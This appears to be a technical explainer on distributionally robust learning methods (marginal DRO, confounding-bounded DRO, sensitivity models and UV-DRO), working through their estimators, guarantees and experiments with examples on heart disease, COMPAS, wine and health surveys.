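$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu-\eta)_+\big] \le \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu-\eta)_+^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 2$, the best $h$ is proportional to the excess itself, so it is smooth whenever the conditional risk is.

This choice also makes the method more conservative than the chosen $\alpha$ requires. The objective multiplies the norm by $1/\alpha$, although $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ would be enough for $p = 2$, as it is for the chi-square set. With the larger factor, the bound covers every subpopulation with a share of at least $\alpha^2$. For example, setting $\alpha = 0.2$ to protect every subpopulation that makes up at least 20% of the population also protects those that make up as little as 4%.

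### The estimator, term by term

For $p = 2$, the problem on a sample of $n$ examples is to choose non-negative attention levels $h_i$, with a mean square of at most 1, that

$$\text{maximise } \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i(\ell_i - \eta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h_i \le h_j + L\,\|x_i - x_j\| \ \text{ for every } i \text{ and } j.$$

Here $L$ limits how fast attention can change with distance. (The published formula has $L/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a constant that the proofs need. The experiments tune the ratio as one number, which $L$ stands for here.)

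There is one smoothness constraint for each ordered pair of examples. The standard step in convex optimisation is to attach a price $B_{ij} \ge 0$ to each and add the priced slack to the objective:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i(\ell_i - \eta) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} B_{ij}\big(L\,\|x_i-x_j\| - h_i + h_j\big).$$

Collecting everything that multiplies $h_i$ gives $\ell_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (B_{ij}-B_{ji}) - \eta$, which is the loss of example $i$ after some adjustment, minus the cutoff. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest weighted average of these numbers, when the weights are non-negative and have a mean square of at most 1, is the root mean square of their positive parts. The prices that give the lowest total recover the constrained maximum, so the training problem is

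$$\min_{\theta,\,\eta,\,B \ge 0}\; \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\left\{ \bigg[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big(\ell_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (B_{ij}-B_{ji}) - \eta\Big)_+^2\bigg]^{1/2} + \frac{L}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} \|x_i - x_j\|\,B_{ij} \right\}.$$

The published version also keeps the expression in braces from falling below $\varepsilon$.

The cutoff $\eta$ works as in joint DRO, but on the adjusted losses. The matrix $B$ is a transport plan that moves $B_{ij}/n$ units of loss from example $i$ to example $j$. This lowers an isolated high loss by spreading it over the neighbours. The last term penalises each transfer in proportion to the distance, and $L$ sets the rate. Removing noise incurs only a small penalty, because an example whose loss is high by chance usually has neighbours with lower losses. If all the members of a group have high losses, those losses can only be moved to distant examples, which incurs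 a large penalty, so they stay above the cutoff.

If $L = 0$, transfers carry no penalty. The optimal plan gives every example the average loss, and the best $\eta$ equals that average, so the method becomes ERM. If $L$ is infinite, no loss can move between different inputs, so $B$ is zero and the method becomes joint DRO with the same 2-norm. Transfers between identical inputs carry no penalty at any $L$, so the estimator automatically pools their labels.

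Ten examples with the losses from the earlier illustration show how the objective behaves between $L = 0$ and infinite $L$. Eight of them form four pairs, each with one loss of 0 and one of 2, and the members of a pair are 0.01 apart. The other two examples have losses of 1.5 and lie 10 units away from the rest. With α = 0.2, the objective is 1.1 at $L = 0$ and 2 at infinite $L$. At $L = 1$, the best plan moves 0.5 from each loss of 2 to its neighbour. No loss then exceeds 1.5, and the transfers add only 0.01, for a total of 1.51. Moving the distant pair's losses to the other examples would add ten times as much to the objective as it removed. Any $L$ between about 0.1 and 50 gives a value of $1.5 + 0.01L$, so a rough guess at $L$ is good enough here. This is only because the distance between the two groups is so large compared with the distance within each pair.

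The whole problem is convex when the loss is convex in the parameters, but $B$ has $n^2$ entries, or 25 million for 5,000 examples. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) write in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* that the computation is often prohibitive and that the approach does not scale to deep networks that can overfit the training data.

### How much data the method needs

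Duchi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the trained model's worst-subpopulation risk exceeds the best achievable value of the $p$-norm bound by at most an amount of the order of

$$n^{-\frac{p-1}{d+1}},$$

apart from a small term that depends on $\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of features. With $p = 2$, halving this error bound takes about $2^{d+1}$ times as much data: 4 times with one feature, 2,048 times with ten, and about two million billion times with fifty. A smaller $p$ brings the target closer to the true worst case but slows convergence further. At $p = 1.5$, halving the bound with ten features takes about four million times the data. The corresponding factor for ERM and joint DRO is at most about 4, whatever the number of features.

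This is because neighbouring data points get farther apart as the number of features grows. The proof requires the sample to resemble the population everywhere in the space of inputs and labels, but a sample of any realistic size leaves a fifty-dimensional space almost empty.

The theorem gives an upper bound on the error for every problem that satisfies its assumptions, so the estimate may converge faster on easier problems. Duchi and colleagues also show that the estimate is an upper bound on the risk up to an error of only about $n^{-1/4}$, which halves with 16 times the data in any dimension. In a small sample, the method is therefore more likely to overstate the worst case than to understate it.

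Marginal DRO performed much better in their simulations than the rate implies. The label was $|x_1|$, and the model was a line through the origin. For 85% of examples, $x_1$ was positive and the label had added noise. For the other 15%, $x_1$ was negative and the label had no noise. A slope of 1 fits the majority and a slope of −1 fits the minority, so the model had to compromise. Up to 49 further features did not affect the label. The researchers trained with α = 0.3 and measured the loss on the worst 5% of inputs. With one or ten features, marginal DRO did substantially better than ERM and joint DRO once there were about 500 examples. With fifty features, it converged more slowly but beat both beyond 1,000 examples.

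In other runs, marginal DRO's loss stayed within 1.2 times that of an oracle that knew the two groups, for every worst-group size tested. It also outperformed joint DRO for values of $L$ spanning several orders of magnitude. Of the three ways of restricting $h$ that the researchers compared, only $p = 2$ still performed well when they trained for a worst 15% and tested on a worst 5%. The larger factor in the objective probably explains this, since α = 0.15 in fact covers groups as small as about 2%.

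These results show that the method can work far from the conditions its theorem requires, but the simulated problem was easy. Only one feature mattered, and the two groups lay on opposite sides of zero. The researchers also used 1,000 held-out inputs with 100 labels each to choose $L$. A designer with that many repeated labels could estimate the conditional risk directly.

### Predicting the loss instead

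Li, Namkoong and Xia estimate the conditional risk differently, because they only evaluate a finished model and don't train one. This lets them use any regression method to fit a second model that predicts the first one's loss from chosen attributes. They fit the second model on one part of the data and compute the CVaR of its predictions on another.

Errors in the predicted losses would bias the result, so they add the average gap between actual and predicted loss among the examples that the second model places in the worst fraction. If that model predicted a loss of 1.4 for the minority in the running example, the CVaR would be 1.4 and the average gap 0.1, giving a corrected figure of 1.5. They prove that the error then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ even if the predicted losses converge at a rate only slightly better than $n^{-1/3}$. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*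 (2020) proposed a similar estimator, but Li, Namkoong and Xia argue that its proof is wrong and that its correction does not remove the bias.

They applied their method to four classifiers of land use in satellite images. On images from before 2014, all four were between 59% and 61% accurate. A network trained to rely on features that predict equally well across settings had the lowest average loss, while a model built on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, did best on the worst-case measure. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was the most accurate, at 56% overall and 38% in Africa, against 51% and 31% for the network with the lowest average loss. The result is useful because the measure was calculated without the later images, but it is only one choice among four models, and the researchers included the CLIP model because earlier work had found it robust.

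In data on 4,788 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, four models for predicting the dose did about equally well, so choosing between them could not remove the high loss that the same measure showed for some patients. On the worst 5% of patients, the loss was up to six times the average.

### Word pairs, wine and reoffending

Duchi and colleagues tested marginal DRO with $p = 2$ on three real datasets. The first, WS353, consists of word pairs that 13 people rated for similarity from 0 to 10. The model predicted a rating from the difference between the two words' vectors, which are lists of numbers representing how each word is used. The researchers trained it on 1,989 individual ratings with α = 0.3 and compared its predictions with the average rating for each pair.

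All the methods had a low average error. On the worst 5% or so of pairs, ERM did little better than random guessing, joint DRO cut the error by nearly half, and marginal DRO cut it further. *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong's earlier version of the paper, reports 246 averaged ratings in the test, so the worst 5% is about a dozen word pairs. The dataset also suits the method unusually well because the same pair occurs many times in training. The estimator can therefore pool its ratings without penalty, and the researchers used repeated ratings to choose $L$.

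The wine experiment involved a harder shift. The researchers trained a linear model on 1,500 red wines to predict a quality score from chemical measurements, then tested it on white wines. Without repeated labels, they could not average out chance in the scores, so they measured the worst groups by raw loss, which joint DRO is designed to minimise. With α = 0.15, marginal DRO still had a lower loss than joint DRO and ERM, both on the white wines as a whole and on worst-case groups of every size they tried. The advantage held for $L$ from 0.1 to 300.

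White wines are not a subpopulation of red ones, however, so no guarantee covers this shift. The result suggests that the method can help even when its assumptions don't hold, but one pair of populations is not enough evidence to predict when it will.

For COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, the researchers trained linear classifiers with α = 0.4 on 100 random train-test splits. They divided each test set into two groups by one attribute at a time, such as female or not, and recorded the error of the group with the higher error. The table gives this error for ERM and, for the other methods, the difference from ERM in percentage points.

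| Attribute | ERM error (%) | Joint DRO, p = 1 | Joint DRO, p = 2 | Marginal DRO, L = 0.01 | Marginal DRO, L = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 37.7 | +5.8 | +10.0 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| Young | 44.6 | +1.2 | +4.0 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| Black | 37.7 | +5.2 | +9.7 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | 37.5 | +7.4 | +9.6 | −1.7 | −2.1 |
| Other race | 37.9 | +6.6 | +10.9 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Female | 37.5 | +5.9 | +9.2 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
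| Misdemeanour | 37.6 | +5.1 | +9.0 | −1.5 | −1.8 |

Joint DRO did worse than ERM on every attribute, and with $p = 2$ it raised most of the errors by 9 points or more. Zhai and colleagues also had poor results on this dataset. The comparison may exaggerate the gap a little, because all the methods used a regularisation strength tuned for ERM.

Marginal DRO's gains were small, and it did not improve on ERM for the split between young defendants and the rest, where ERM did worst. According to the paper's text, the largest gain was 3 points, on the split between young and old, but the largest in its table is 2.6 points, for defendants of other races.

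It is also doubtful that the gains come from protecting the worst group. At $L = 0$ the method is ERM, and at $L = 0.001$ defendants' weights can hardly differ, so the results should approach ERM's as $L$ falls. Instead, the errors were slightly lower at 0.001 than at 0.01. Some training detail, such as the effective regularisation strength, may account for part of the improvement.

The earlier version of the paper also reports results for larger values of $L$. At $L = 100$, marginal DRO did nearly as badly as joint DRO with $p = 2$, as the theory predicts. At $L = 10$, it lowered the error on the young split by 2.2 points and left the errors on the other splits within about a point of ERM's. This looks more like the intended effect, since the improvement came where ERM's error was highest. But a designer without group labels would have had no direct way to tell that 10 was a better choice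 than 100.

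## Bounding an unmeasured confounder by its largest possible effect

Marginal DRO does nothing for smokers when nobody recorded smoking, because it assumes that the distribution of labels given the features stays fixed. Duchi and colleagues relax that assumption without asking what the missing variable is. They assume only that knowing it would not change the expected loss by much. The data are "at most δ-confounded" if, for every $x$ and $c$ that can occur,

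$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta;x,y)\mid x,c]-\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta;x,y)\mid x]\,\big|\le\delta.$$

In the heart-disease example, with the squared loss and a predicted risk of $q$, the left-hand side is $|1-2q|$ times the gap between the disease rate given $x$ and $c$ and the rate given $x$ alone. Among patients who are not obese, the rate is 40% for smokers and 8.5% overall, a gap of 0.315. At ERM's prediction of 8.5%, smoking changes the expected loss by 0.83 × 0.315 = 0.26. If the limit must hold for every prediction a model could make, δ must be 0.315. Because δ depends only on the largest gap, however rare the value of $c$ that causes it, a trait found in one patient in a thousand can determine δ for all patients.

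The aim is now a low loss on every subpopulation of share α defined by $x$ and $c$ together. The average loss of such a subpopulation is at most δ above the average conditional risk for its features, so the new worst case exceeds marginal DRO's by at most δ. The marginal DRO solution is therefore within δ of the best achievable worst case, and nearly optimal if δ is small. But adding the same constant to every model's worst case cannot change which model is best, so a method that uses δ to choose a better model has to do more than add it to the marginal DRO objective.

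### An extra charge for moving losses

Marginal DRO gives each training example an attention level $h_i$ and requires these levels to vary smoothly with the features. With a hidden variable, two patients with the same features may deserve different levels. Duchi and colleagues therefore add a correction of at most δ in either direction to the smooth function. Since one patient's level may go up by δ and another's down by δ, the smoothness constraint becomes

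$$h_i-h_j\le L\,\|x_i-x_j\|+2\delta.$$

The estimator's penalty on transfers of loss between examples changes in the same way, to

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(L\,\|x_i-x_j\|+2\delta\big)\,B_{ij}.$$

Like $L$, the δ in these two formulas is the original quantity divided by the constant $\varepsilon$. Each unit of loss moved now incurs a fixed penalty as well as one that depends on distance. With δ = 0, this is marginal DRO. If δ is large enough, no transfer is worthwhile and the method becomes joint DRO. For values in between, pooling the labels of identical inputs incurs a penalty, because patients with identical inputs may differ in $c$.

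This happens quickly in the ten examples from the previous section. At $L = 1$ and α = 0.2, the marginal objective was 1.51. The extra term raises it to 1.51 + 2δ. When δ reaches 0.245, the objective is 2, the same as for joint DRO, and the best plan moves nothing.

Duchi and colleagues prove that, for a fixed model, the estimate is very likely to be an upper bound on the $p$-norm version of the confounded worst case, apart from an error that shrinks as the sample grows. They do not prove that it converges to the true value, and usually it will not. The correction in the theory depends only on $x$ and $c$, but $c$ is missing from the sample, so the correction can be set separately for each patient. The worst case can then give high weight to patients who fell ill by chance, and more data do not remove the resulting overestimate.

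### The confounded simulation

To test the estimator, Duchi and colleagues reused their earlier simulation of a majority and a minority, but replaced the random noise in the majority's labels with a hidden variable:

$$y = |x_1| + \mathbf{1}\{x_1\ge 0\}\,c.$$

The variable $c$ takes values between −1 and 1. (The published list contains 0.5 twice; one is presumably a misprint for −0.5.) They trained with α = 0.1 and several values of δ. For each value of $c$, they measured the loss on the worst 5% of inputs, using 2,000 inputs with 10 labels each.

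The further $c$ was from zero, the more it changed the expected loss. The researchers say that, roughly as they expected, larger assumed values of δ gave lower worst-case losses as the actual confounding grew, while joint DRO and ERM did worse. They show the losses only in a figure, so the size of the gains is hard to judge. The result supports the idea that an intermediate δ can beat both extremes, but the researchers could see which δ suited which $c$ because they had created $c$ themselves.

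### Limits on selection as uncertainty sets

Statisticians who study cause and effect have long used similar limits. When people choose their own treatment, hidden differences between those who take it and those who don't can distort its estimated effect. A sensitivity analysis asks how strong these differences would have to be to change the conclusion. In the marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, a parameter Λ limits how far a hidden variable $u$ can alter the odds of treatment:

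$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\le\frac{\text{odds}(\text{treated}\mid x,u)}{\text{odds}(\text{treated}\mid x)}\le\Lambda.$$

With Λ = 2, a person whose recorded features suggest a 50% chance of treatment may really have a chance between 33% and 67%. With Λ = 1, hidden variables have no influence on who gets treated.

Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, apply this idea to who ends up in the training data. People who distrust health authorities, for example, may be less likely to answer a health survey. The researchers assume that, among people with the same features, the label can change the probability of selection by a factor of at most Γ. This is equivalent to

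$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\le\frac{p_{\text{test}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)}\le\Gamma.$$

The distribution of the features may change almost freely. At each $x$, the worst case gives the labels with the highest losses a weight of Γ and the rest a weight of 1/Γ. The weights average 1 if the first set makes up a fraction 1/(Γ + 1) of the total. With Γ = 4, for instance, the worst fifth counts four times and everyone else a quarter of a time. The same argument that gave the dual form of CVaR turns this into a single minimisation:

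$$\min_{\theta,\,\eta(\cdot)}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\tfrac{1}{\Gamma}\,\ell+\big(1-\tfrac{1}{\Gamma}\big)\,\eta(x)+\big(\Gamma-\tfrac{1}{\Gamma}\big)\big(\ell-\eta(x)\big)_+\Big].$$

The cutoff η is now a function of the features, and Sahoo and colleagues train a second neural network to represent it.

A single cutoff for all inputs would also guard against changes in the features, but it can misdirect the caution. In an example from the paper, the label is 4 or −4 for one kind of input and 10 or −10 for another, with a two-thirds probability of the positive value in both cases. ERM predicts 1.33 and 3.33. If the positive values might be overrepresented, both predictions should move towards zero, and at Γ = 1.5 the method with a varying cutoff predicts 0 for both. With a single cutoff, the first prediction stays at 1.33 and the second falls to 1.0, because the worst case concentrates on the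 inputs with larger errors even though the model can already distinguish the two kinds.

In the heart-disease example, the clinic's rate among non-obese patients is about 4.3 times the training rate, so Γ must be at least 4.3. The method then predicts about 36.5% for these patients, which is correct for the clinic. But the same Γ applies to obese patients, whose rate rises by a factor of only 1.5. For them it allows any rate from 5% to 82%, so the safest prediction is 50%, although their true rate in the clinic is 32.5%. Limiting the change in smoking itself would require a factor of 9. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) also limits the change in outcomes instead of the hidden variable, to apply a trial's results to a new population.

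Sahoo and colleagues tested their method on a real shift between two American health surveys from 2021. They trained models to predict a score for anxiety and depression from 44 features, using an online survey with 1.1 million responses but a response rate of only 2–10%. They then tested the models on a telephone survey of 423,807 people with a response rate of 44%. As Γ increased, the loss fell on the telephone survey and rose on the online survey, until Γ became too large and both rose. The varying cutoff gave a lower loss on the telephone survey than the single cutoff at every Γ tested. This is better evidence than a simulation, but the telephone survey did not measure the same score, so the researchers estimated it from a related question. People may also answer such questions differently by phone.

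Language models raise a similar problem, because the text may not reveal who wrote it or why. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, assume access to unlabelled text from the target population. They first adjust the training loss for the visible differences between the two sets of text, and then add a penalty for the invisible ones:

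$$\text{adjusted loss}+\kappa\,\sigma\,\nu.$$

Here σ measures how poorly the visible features predict the loss (or, for some tasks, the label), and ν grows with the visible difference between the populations. The designer chooses κ, the assumed strength of the hidden variables. Unlike a constant δ, this penalty depends on the model, so it can change which model is best.

The experiments tested 11 values of κ on each of two datasets. In EmoBank, where the task is to rate how positive a sentence is, the training sentences came from writers who meant to be positive and the test sentences from writers who meant to be negative. The improvement over the adjusted loss alone was largest at κ of about 0.8. For hate speech detection, with training comments from Reddit and test comments from Gab, it was largest at about 0.06. Performance declined at higher values on both datasets. A value of κ that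 suits one dataset may therefore be more than ten times too large for another.

### Deciding whom to treat

Instead of predicting an outcome, a model may choose who receives a treatment. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, look for the rule π with the best worst-case average outcome,

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{Q\in\mathcal{P}(\Lambda)}\;\mathbb{E}_Q\big[Y(\pi(x))\big],$$

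where $\mathcal{P}(\Lambda)$ contains every distribution that fits the observed data and respects the limit Λ. A more cautious version maximises the worst-case improvement over treating nobody.

In a simulation with a true Λ of about 4.5, a rule that ignored hidden variables treated 95% of people. The rules from both robust criteria treated fewer people as the assumed Λ increased. The cautious version had its best average outcome at an assumed Λ of about 2.7, well below the true value. This makes sense because a set just large enough to contain the true distribution also contains worse ones. A designer who knew the true Λ might therefore still get better average results by assuming a smaller one.

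### A number the data cannot reveal

No amount of training data can determine δ. Among non-obese patients, 8.5% fall ill. Every non-obese patient may have a risk of 8.5%, in which case no hidden variable matters and δ is 0. Or 8.5% of them may carry an unrecorded trait that makes illness certain, while the rest never fall ill. The gap in expected loss at ERM's prediction is then 0.76. Both explanations produce the same records. Sahoo and colleagues call the choice of Γ a key limitation of their work for the same reason.

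The usual remedy is to hide a recorded variable, measure how much its absence matters, and assume that the unmeasured variable is about as strong. Sahoo and colleagues suggest a version for Γ that needs the target population's features. They treat each feature in turn as the label, estimate the factor by which its distribution given the other features differs between the two populations, and take the largest factor or a high quantile. Lin and colleagues instead compare their model's features with a richer representation of the same text.

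Such benchmarks fail if the missing variable is stronger than the recorded ones. Hiding obesity would change the heart-disease rate by less than 13 percentage points for either group, which suggests a δ below 0.13, but smoking requires a δ of 0.315. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) reports a case in which none of the recorded variables predicted one of the outcomes well. A benchmark based on such variables is little guide to how strong a hidden variable could be.

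Evidence from outside the training sample is more informative. With data from two hospitals, Sahoo and colleagues suggest checking which values of Γ make a model trained at one work well at the other. This gives an order of magnitude for Γ, although a third hospital may differ more. Jin and colleagues used a job-training study that randomly assigned eligibility among 9,223 applicants, about 23% of whom did not follow their assignment. The random assignment allowed them to bound the effect of training without any assumption about Λ. They then chose the smallest Λ for which their own lower bounds were at least as conservative as those from random assignment for 80% of applicants. This Λ was 2.5 for the improvement criterion and 4.5 for the other, although the applicants and their hidden differences were the same.

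*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), which concerns consumer panels simulated by language models, uses a limit much like δ on the change in the average outcome at each $x$. It suggests using the measured shift in the features to set the limit's largest plausible value, citing evidence that the hidden shift is typically no larger. That rule looks risky for tabular data, where Liu and colleagues traced most large losses of accuracy mainly to hidden shift. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because Liu and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy rather than the size of the shift. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) can calculate its limit from unlabelled target data, but only because it assumes that the shift affects the features and not the hidden confounders.

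Researchers who estimate treatment effects can report a tipping point instead of choosing a value. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* defines the tipping point as the smallest Λ at which the data no longer rule out a zero effect. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) calculates how strong a hidden variable must be before it could reverse the sign of an estimate, 0.292 in one test, and plots the recorded variables for comparison. Readers can then judge whether a hidden variable that strong is plausible.

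A predictive model has no effect estimate whose sign could reverse, and its designer must choose a value of δ or Γ before training it. Jin and colleagues recommend examining the results for a range of Λ, and the designer could do the same with δ or Γ. For non-obese patients in the heart-disease example, increasing Γ from 1 raises the predicted risk from 8.5% up to 50%. Choosing a value requires some idea of what the missing variable might be.

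## Adding the unmeasured variable to the set of possible shifts

In UV-DRO, Srivastava and colleagues replace the single number δ with a value of the missing variable for every training example. Once each patient in the heart-disease data has a smoking status, even a guessed one, the difference between the general population and the clinic becomes a covariate shift in the pair $(x, c)$, so methods for covariate shift apply. The model takes only $x$ as input, but training uses the values of $c$ to determine which examples could become more common together.

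Duchi and colleagues define the same uncertainty set, but their penalty on moving losses rises by the same amount for every pair of patients unless values of $c$ are available to limit the increase to pairs that differ in $c$.

### What the missing variable must account for

The method rests on one assumption:

$$p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x, c) = p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x, c).$$

In the invented figures, a smoker who is not obese must have a 40% risk of heart disease both in the general population and in the clinic. Only the number of such patients may change. This condition is demanding because $c$ must include everything relevant that differs between the two settings. If smokers in the clinic also drink more than other smokers, and drinking raises their risk, then $c$ must cover drinking as well as smoking.

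Srivastava and colleagues give a test based on a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each variable to every variable it directly influences. The designer adds a selector $z$, which is 0 for training examples and 1 for deployment examples. The assumption holds if $x$ and $c$ together d-separate $z$ from $y$.

*d-Separation Without Tears* (Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, 2000) explains d-separation by treating dependence as connection. A path is any sequence of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Two variables can carry information about each other only if an open path connects them. When a path runs through a middle variable $b$ in a chain ($a \to b \to d$) or a fork ($a \leftarrow b \to d$), it is open until $b$ is known, which blocks it. In a collider ($a \to b \leftarrow d$), the path is blocked until $b$, or anything $b$ influences, is known. For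 instance, colds and smoking may be unrelated in the population, but both cause coughing, so among people who cough, someone without a cold is more likely to smoke. If the known variables block every path between $z$ and $y$, they d-separate $z$ from $y$, and $z$ then adds no information about $y$.

In the heart-disease example, smoking influences weight, heart disease and admission to the clinic, and weight influences heart disease. Two paths lead from the selector to the label:

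$$z \leftarrow c \to y \qquad \text{and} \qquad z \leftarrow c \to x \to y.$$

Knowing a patient's weight blocks the second path but leaves the first open. Knowing smoking status as well blocks both.

Srivastava and colleagues describe the test as necessary and sufficient, but their proposition gives only one direction. If a path stays open, the label may still have the same distribution in both settings, because two effects can happen to cancel. More importantly, the test depends on the graph being correct, which the training data cannot confirm because the designer has no labels from the clinic. A model can also lose robustness even when the confounders are recorded. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) gives two reasons: the label's dependence on $x$ and $c$ together may change, and the measurements of $c$ may be noisy.

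### Drawing the variable from the features and the label

Nobody recorded $c$, but the method does not need each patient's true value. It needs examples with the right joint distribution, and

$$p(x, y)\, p(c \mid x, y) = p(x, c, y).$$

The training data supply the first factor. If the designer can sample $c$ from the second, the completed examples follow the full distribution, even if many individual values of $c$ are wrong.

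Among 1,000 patients who are not obese, the invented rates give 85 who are ill and 915 who are well. Of these patients, 100 smoke, of whom 40 are ill and 60 are well. Smokers are therefore 47% of the ill patients and 6.6% of the healthy ones. If we ignore who smokes and randomly mark ill patients as smokers with probability 47% and healthy ones with probability 6.6%, we will mark about 40 ill patients and 60 healthy ones. The marked group has a disease rate of about 40%, the same as the real smokers, although most of the people in it do not smoke.

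Now suppose the guesser sees only $x$ and marks a random tenth of the patients. About 8.5 of the 100 marked patients are ill, so "smokers" have the same disease rate as everyone else. In general, a value $\tilde c$ drawn from $p(c \mid x)$ is independent of the label given the features, and so

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta; x, y) \mid x, \tilde c\,] = \mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta; x, y) \mid x].$$

The guessed variable adds nothing, and UV-DRO gives the same solution as marginal DRO.

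Statisticians who fill in missing values have met the same problem. D'Agostino McGowan, Lotspeich and Hepler (2023), in *The 'Why' behind including 'Y' in your imputation model*, prove that random draws of a missing covariate must take the outcome into account to keep the estimated relationship unbiased. In their example, the outcome rises by 2 for each unit of the covariate, and 37.5% of the covariate's values are missing. Their figures imply that random draws made without the outcome would preserve the covariate's variance, 1.25, but reduce its covariance with the outcome from 2.5 to 1.75, so the estimated slope would be 1.4 instead of 2. Analysts who instead fill each gap with a single predicted value should leave the outcome out.

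Using the label this way can look like cheating. In *Addressing Missing Exposures in Causal Inference*, Wang, Stuart and Barnatchez (2026) describe a similar reluctance to use the outcome when imputing a missing exposure. They trace it to the advice that researchers should design a study without looking at its outcomes. They conclude that random draws of the exposure should generally use the outcome anyway, because draws based only on the other covariates weaken the estimated association between exposure and outcome.

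In UV-DRO, the label cannot leak into the predictions, because $c$ is never an input to the model. The model could not usefully take $c$ as an input anyway, because the label is unknown when the model is in use. Without the label, we cannot draw $c$ from $p(c \mid x, y)$, and a draw from $p(c \mid x)$ contains no information about the label that $x$ lacks.

The case is different when users can supply $c$ or something related to it, because the model should then take that as an input. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, adding variables influenced by the hidden confounder reduced prediction error in new environments. But designers often have extra information only during development. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of sensitive demographic categories, which an organisation may collect for training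 but not have when it uses the model.

### The objective

The uncertainty set contains every distribution of features and missing variable together that makes up at least a share α of the training distribution:

$$\mathcal{P}^{\alpha}_{x,c} = \{\, Q : p_{\text{train}}(x,c) = aQ + (1-a)Q' \ \text{ for some } a \ge \alpha \text{ and some } Q' \,\}.$$

Within each combination of $x$ and $c$, the labels keep their training distribution. The model minimises the worst expected loss over this set:

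$$\min_\theta \max_{Q \in \mathcal{P}^{\alpha}_{x,c}} \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim Q}\big[\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta; x, y) \mid x, c]\big].$$

The inner maximum is the CVaR of the conditional risk given both $x$ and $c$, by the same duality as before. For any model, this is at least as large as the worst case under marginal DRO, because marginal DRO also averages the loss over $c$, and no larger than the worst case under joint DRO, which does not average the loss over either $c$ or the outcome. The table compares the three on the invented patients who are not obese, with α = 0.1 and squared loss.

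| Method | Worst-case loss of ERM's prediction, 8.5% | Prediction chosen | Smokers' loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal DRO | 0.078 | 8.5% | 0.339 | 0.078 |
| UV-DRO | 0.339 | 40% | 0.240 | 0.177 |
| Joint DRO | 0.71 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

UV-DRO's worst tenth is exactly the smokers, so it does better than joint DRO both for them and for patients overall. Its average loss is still more than twice ERM's, and the result depends on α. At α = 0.2, smokers can make up at most half of the worst subpopulation, and UV-DRO predicts 22.5%, well below the clinic's 36.5%.

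How much $c$ reveals about the label beyond $x$ determines where UV-DRO falls between marginal DRO and joint DRO. If $c$ adds no information, UV-DRO reduces to marginal DRO. It becomes joint DRO if $c$ reveals the label completely, because no randomness in the label is left to average over. This would happen if the guesser wrote "has heart disease" for every ill patient. The guess therefore has to add some information about the label without determining it.

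### What changes in the estimator

Each patient has only one outcome, so estimating the conditional risk given $(x, c)$ raises the same problem as estimating it given $x$. Srivastava and colleagues solve it in the same way, with the $p = 2$ estimator from marginal DRO. Only the distance changes. Attention levels must now satisfy

$$h_i - h_j \le L\big(\|x_i - x_j\| + \|c_i - c_j\|\big),$$

and the penalty on moving losses becomes

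$$\frac{L}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} \big(\|x_i - x_j\| + \|c_i - c_j\|\big)\, B_{ij}.$$

Two patients now count as neighbours only if they are similar in both the features and the missing variable. In the ten examples used to illustrate marginal DRO, the objective was 1.51 at $L = 1$ and α = 0.2, because each of the four losses of 2 was paired with a loss of 0 from a near-identical patient, and loss could be moved between the two with almost no penalty. Suppose that $c$ is 1 for the four patients with a loss of 2 and 0 for the others. The members of each pair are then 1.01 apart instead of 0.01, so moving losses between them no longer lowers the objective, which rises to 2. The high losses now look like those of a group with something in common. If both members of every pair have the same $c$, the objective stays at 1.51.

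The same constant, $L$, applies to both distances, so the designer has to decide what difference in $c$ should count as equal to a given difference in $x$. The answer is far from obvious if $x$ is an image and $c$ is a sentence.

The matrix $B$ still has an entry for every ordered pair of examples. The paper's digit experiment uses 4,000 images, so $B$ has 16 million entries, and the matrix of distances is equally large. At four bytes an entry, each matrix takes 64 megabytes, which an ordinary computer can handle. With 100,000 examples, each would take 40 gigabytes. Srivastava and colleagues give the cost of annotation, not computation, as their reason for using only part of the data.

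Adding $c$ also makes the statistical problem harder, because the paper gives a convergence rate of $n^{-1/d}$ and $d$ now has to include the dimensions of $c$.

### Why robustness can reduce average accuracy

Under plain covariate shift, a good enough model need not trade accuracy on the training population for accuracy on the new one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, if the model family contains the true relationship, maximum likelihood (ERM with the negative log-probability as the loss) is minimax optimal, meaning that no other method has a substantially better worst-case guarantee. If the family does not contain it, weighting the examples can help.

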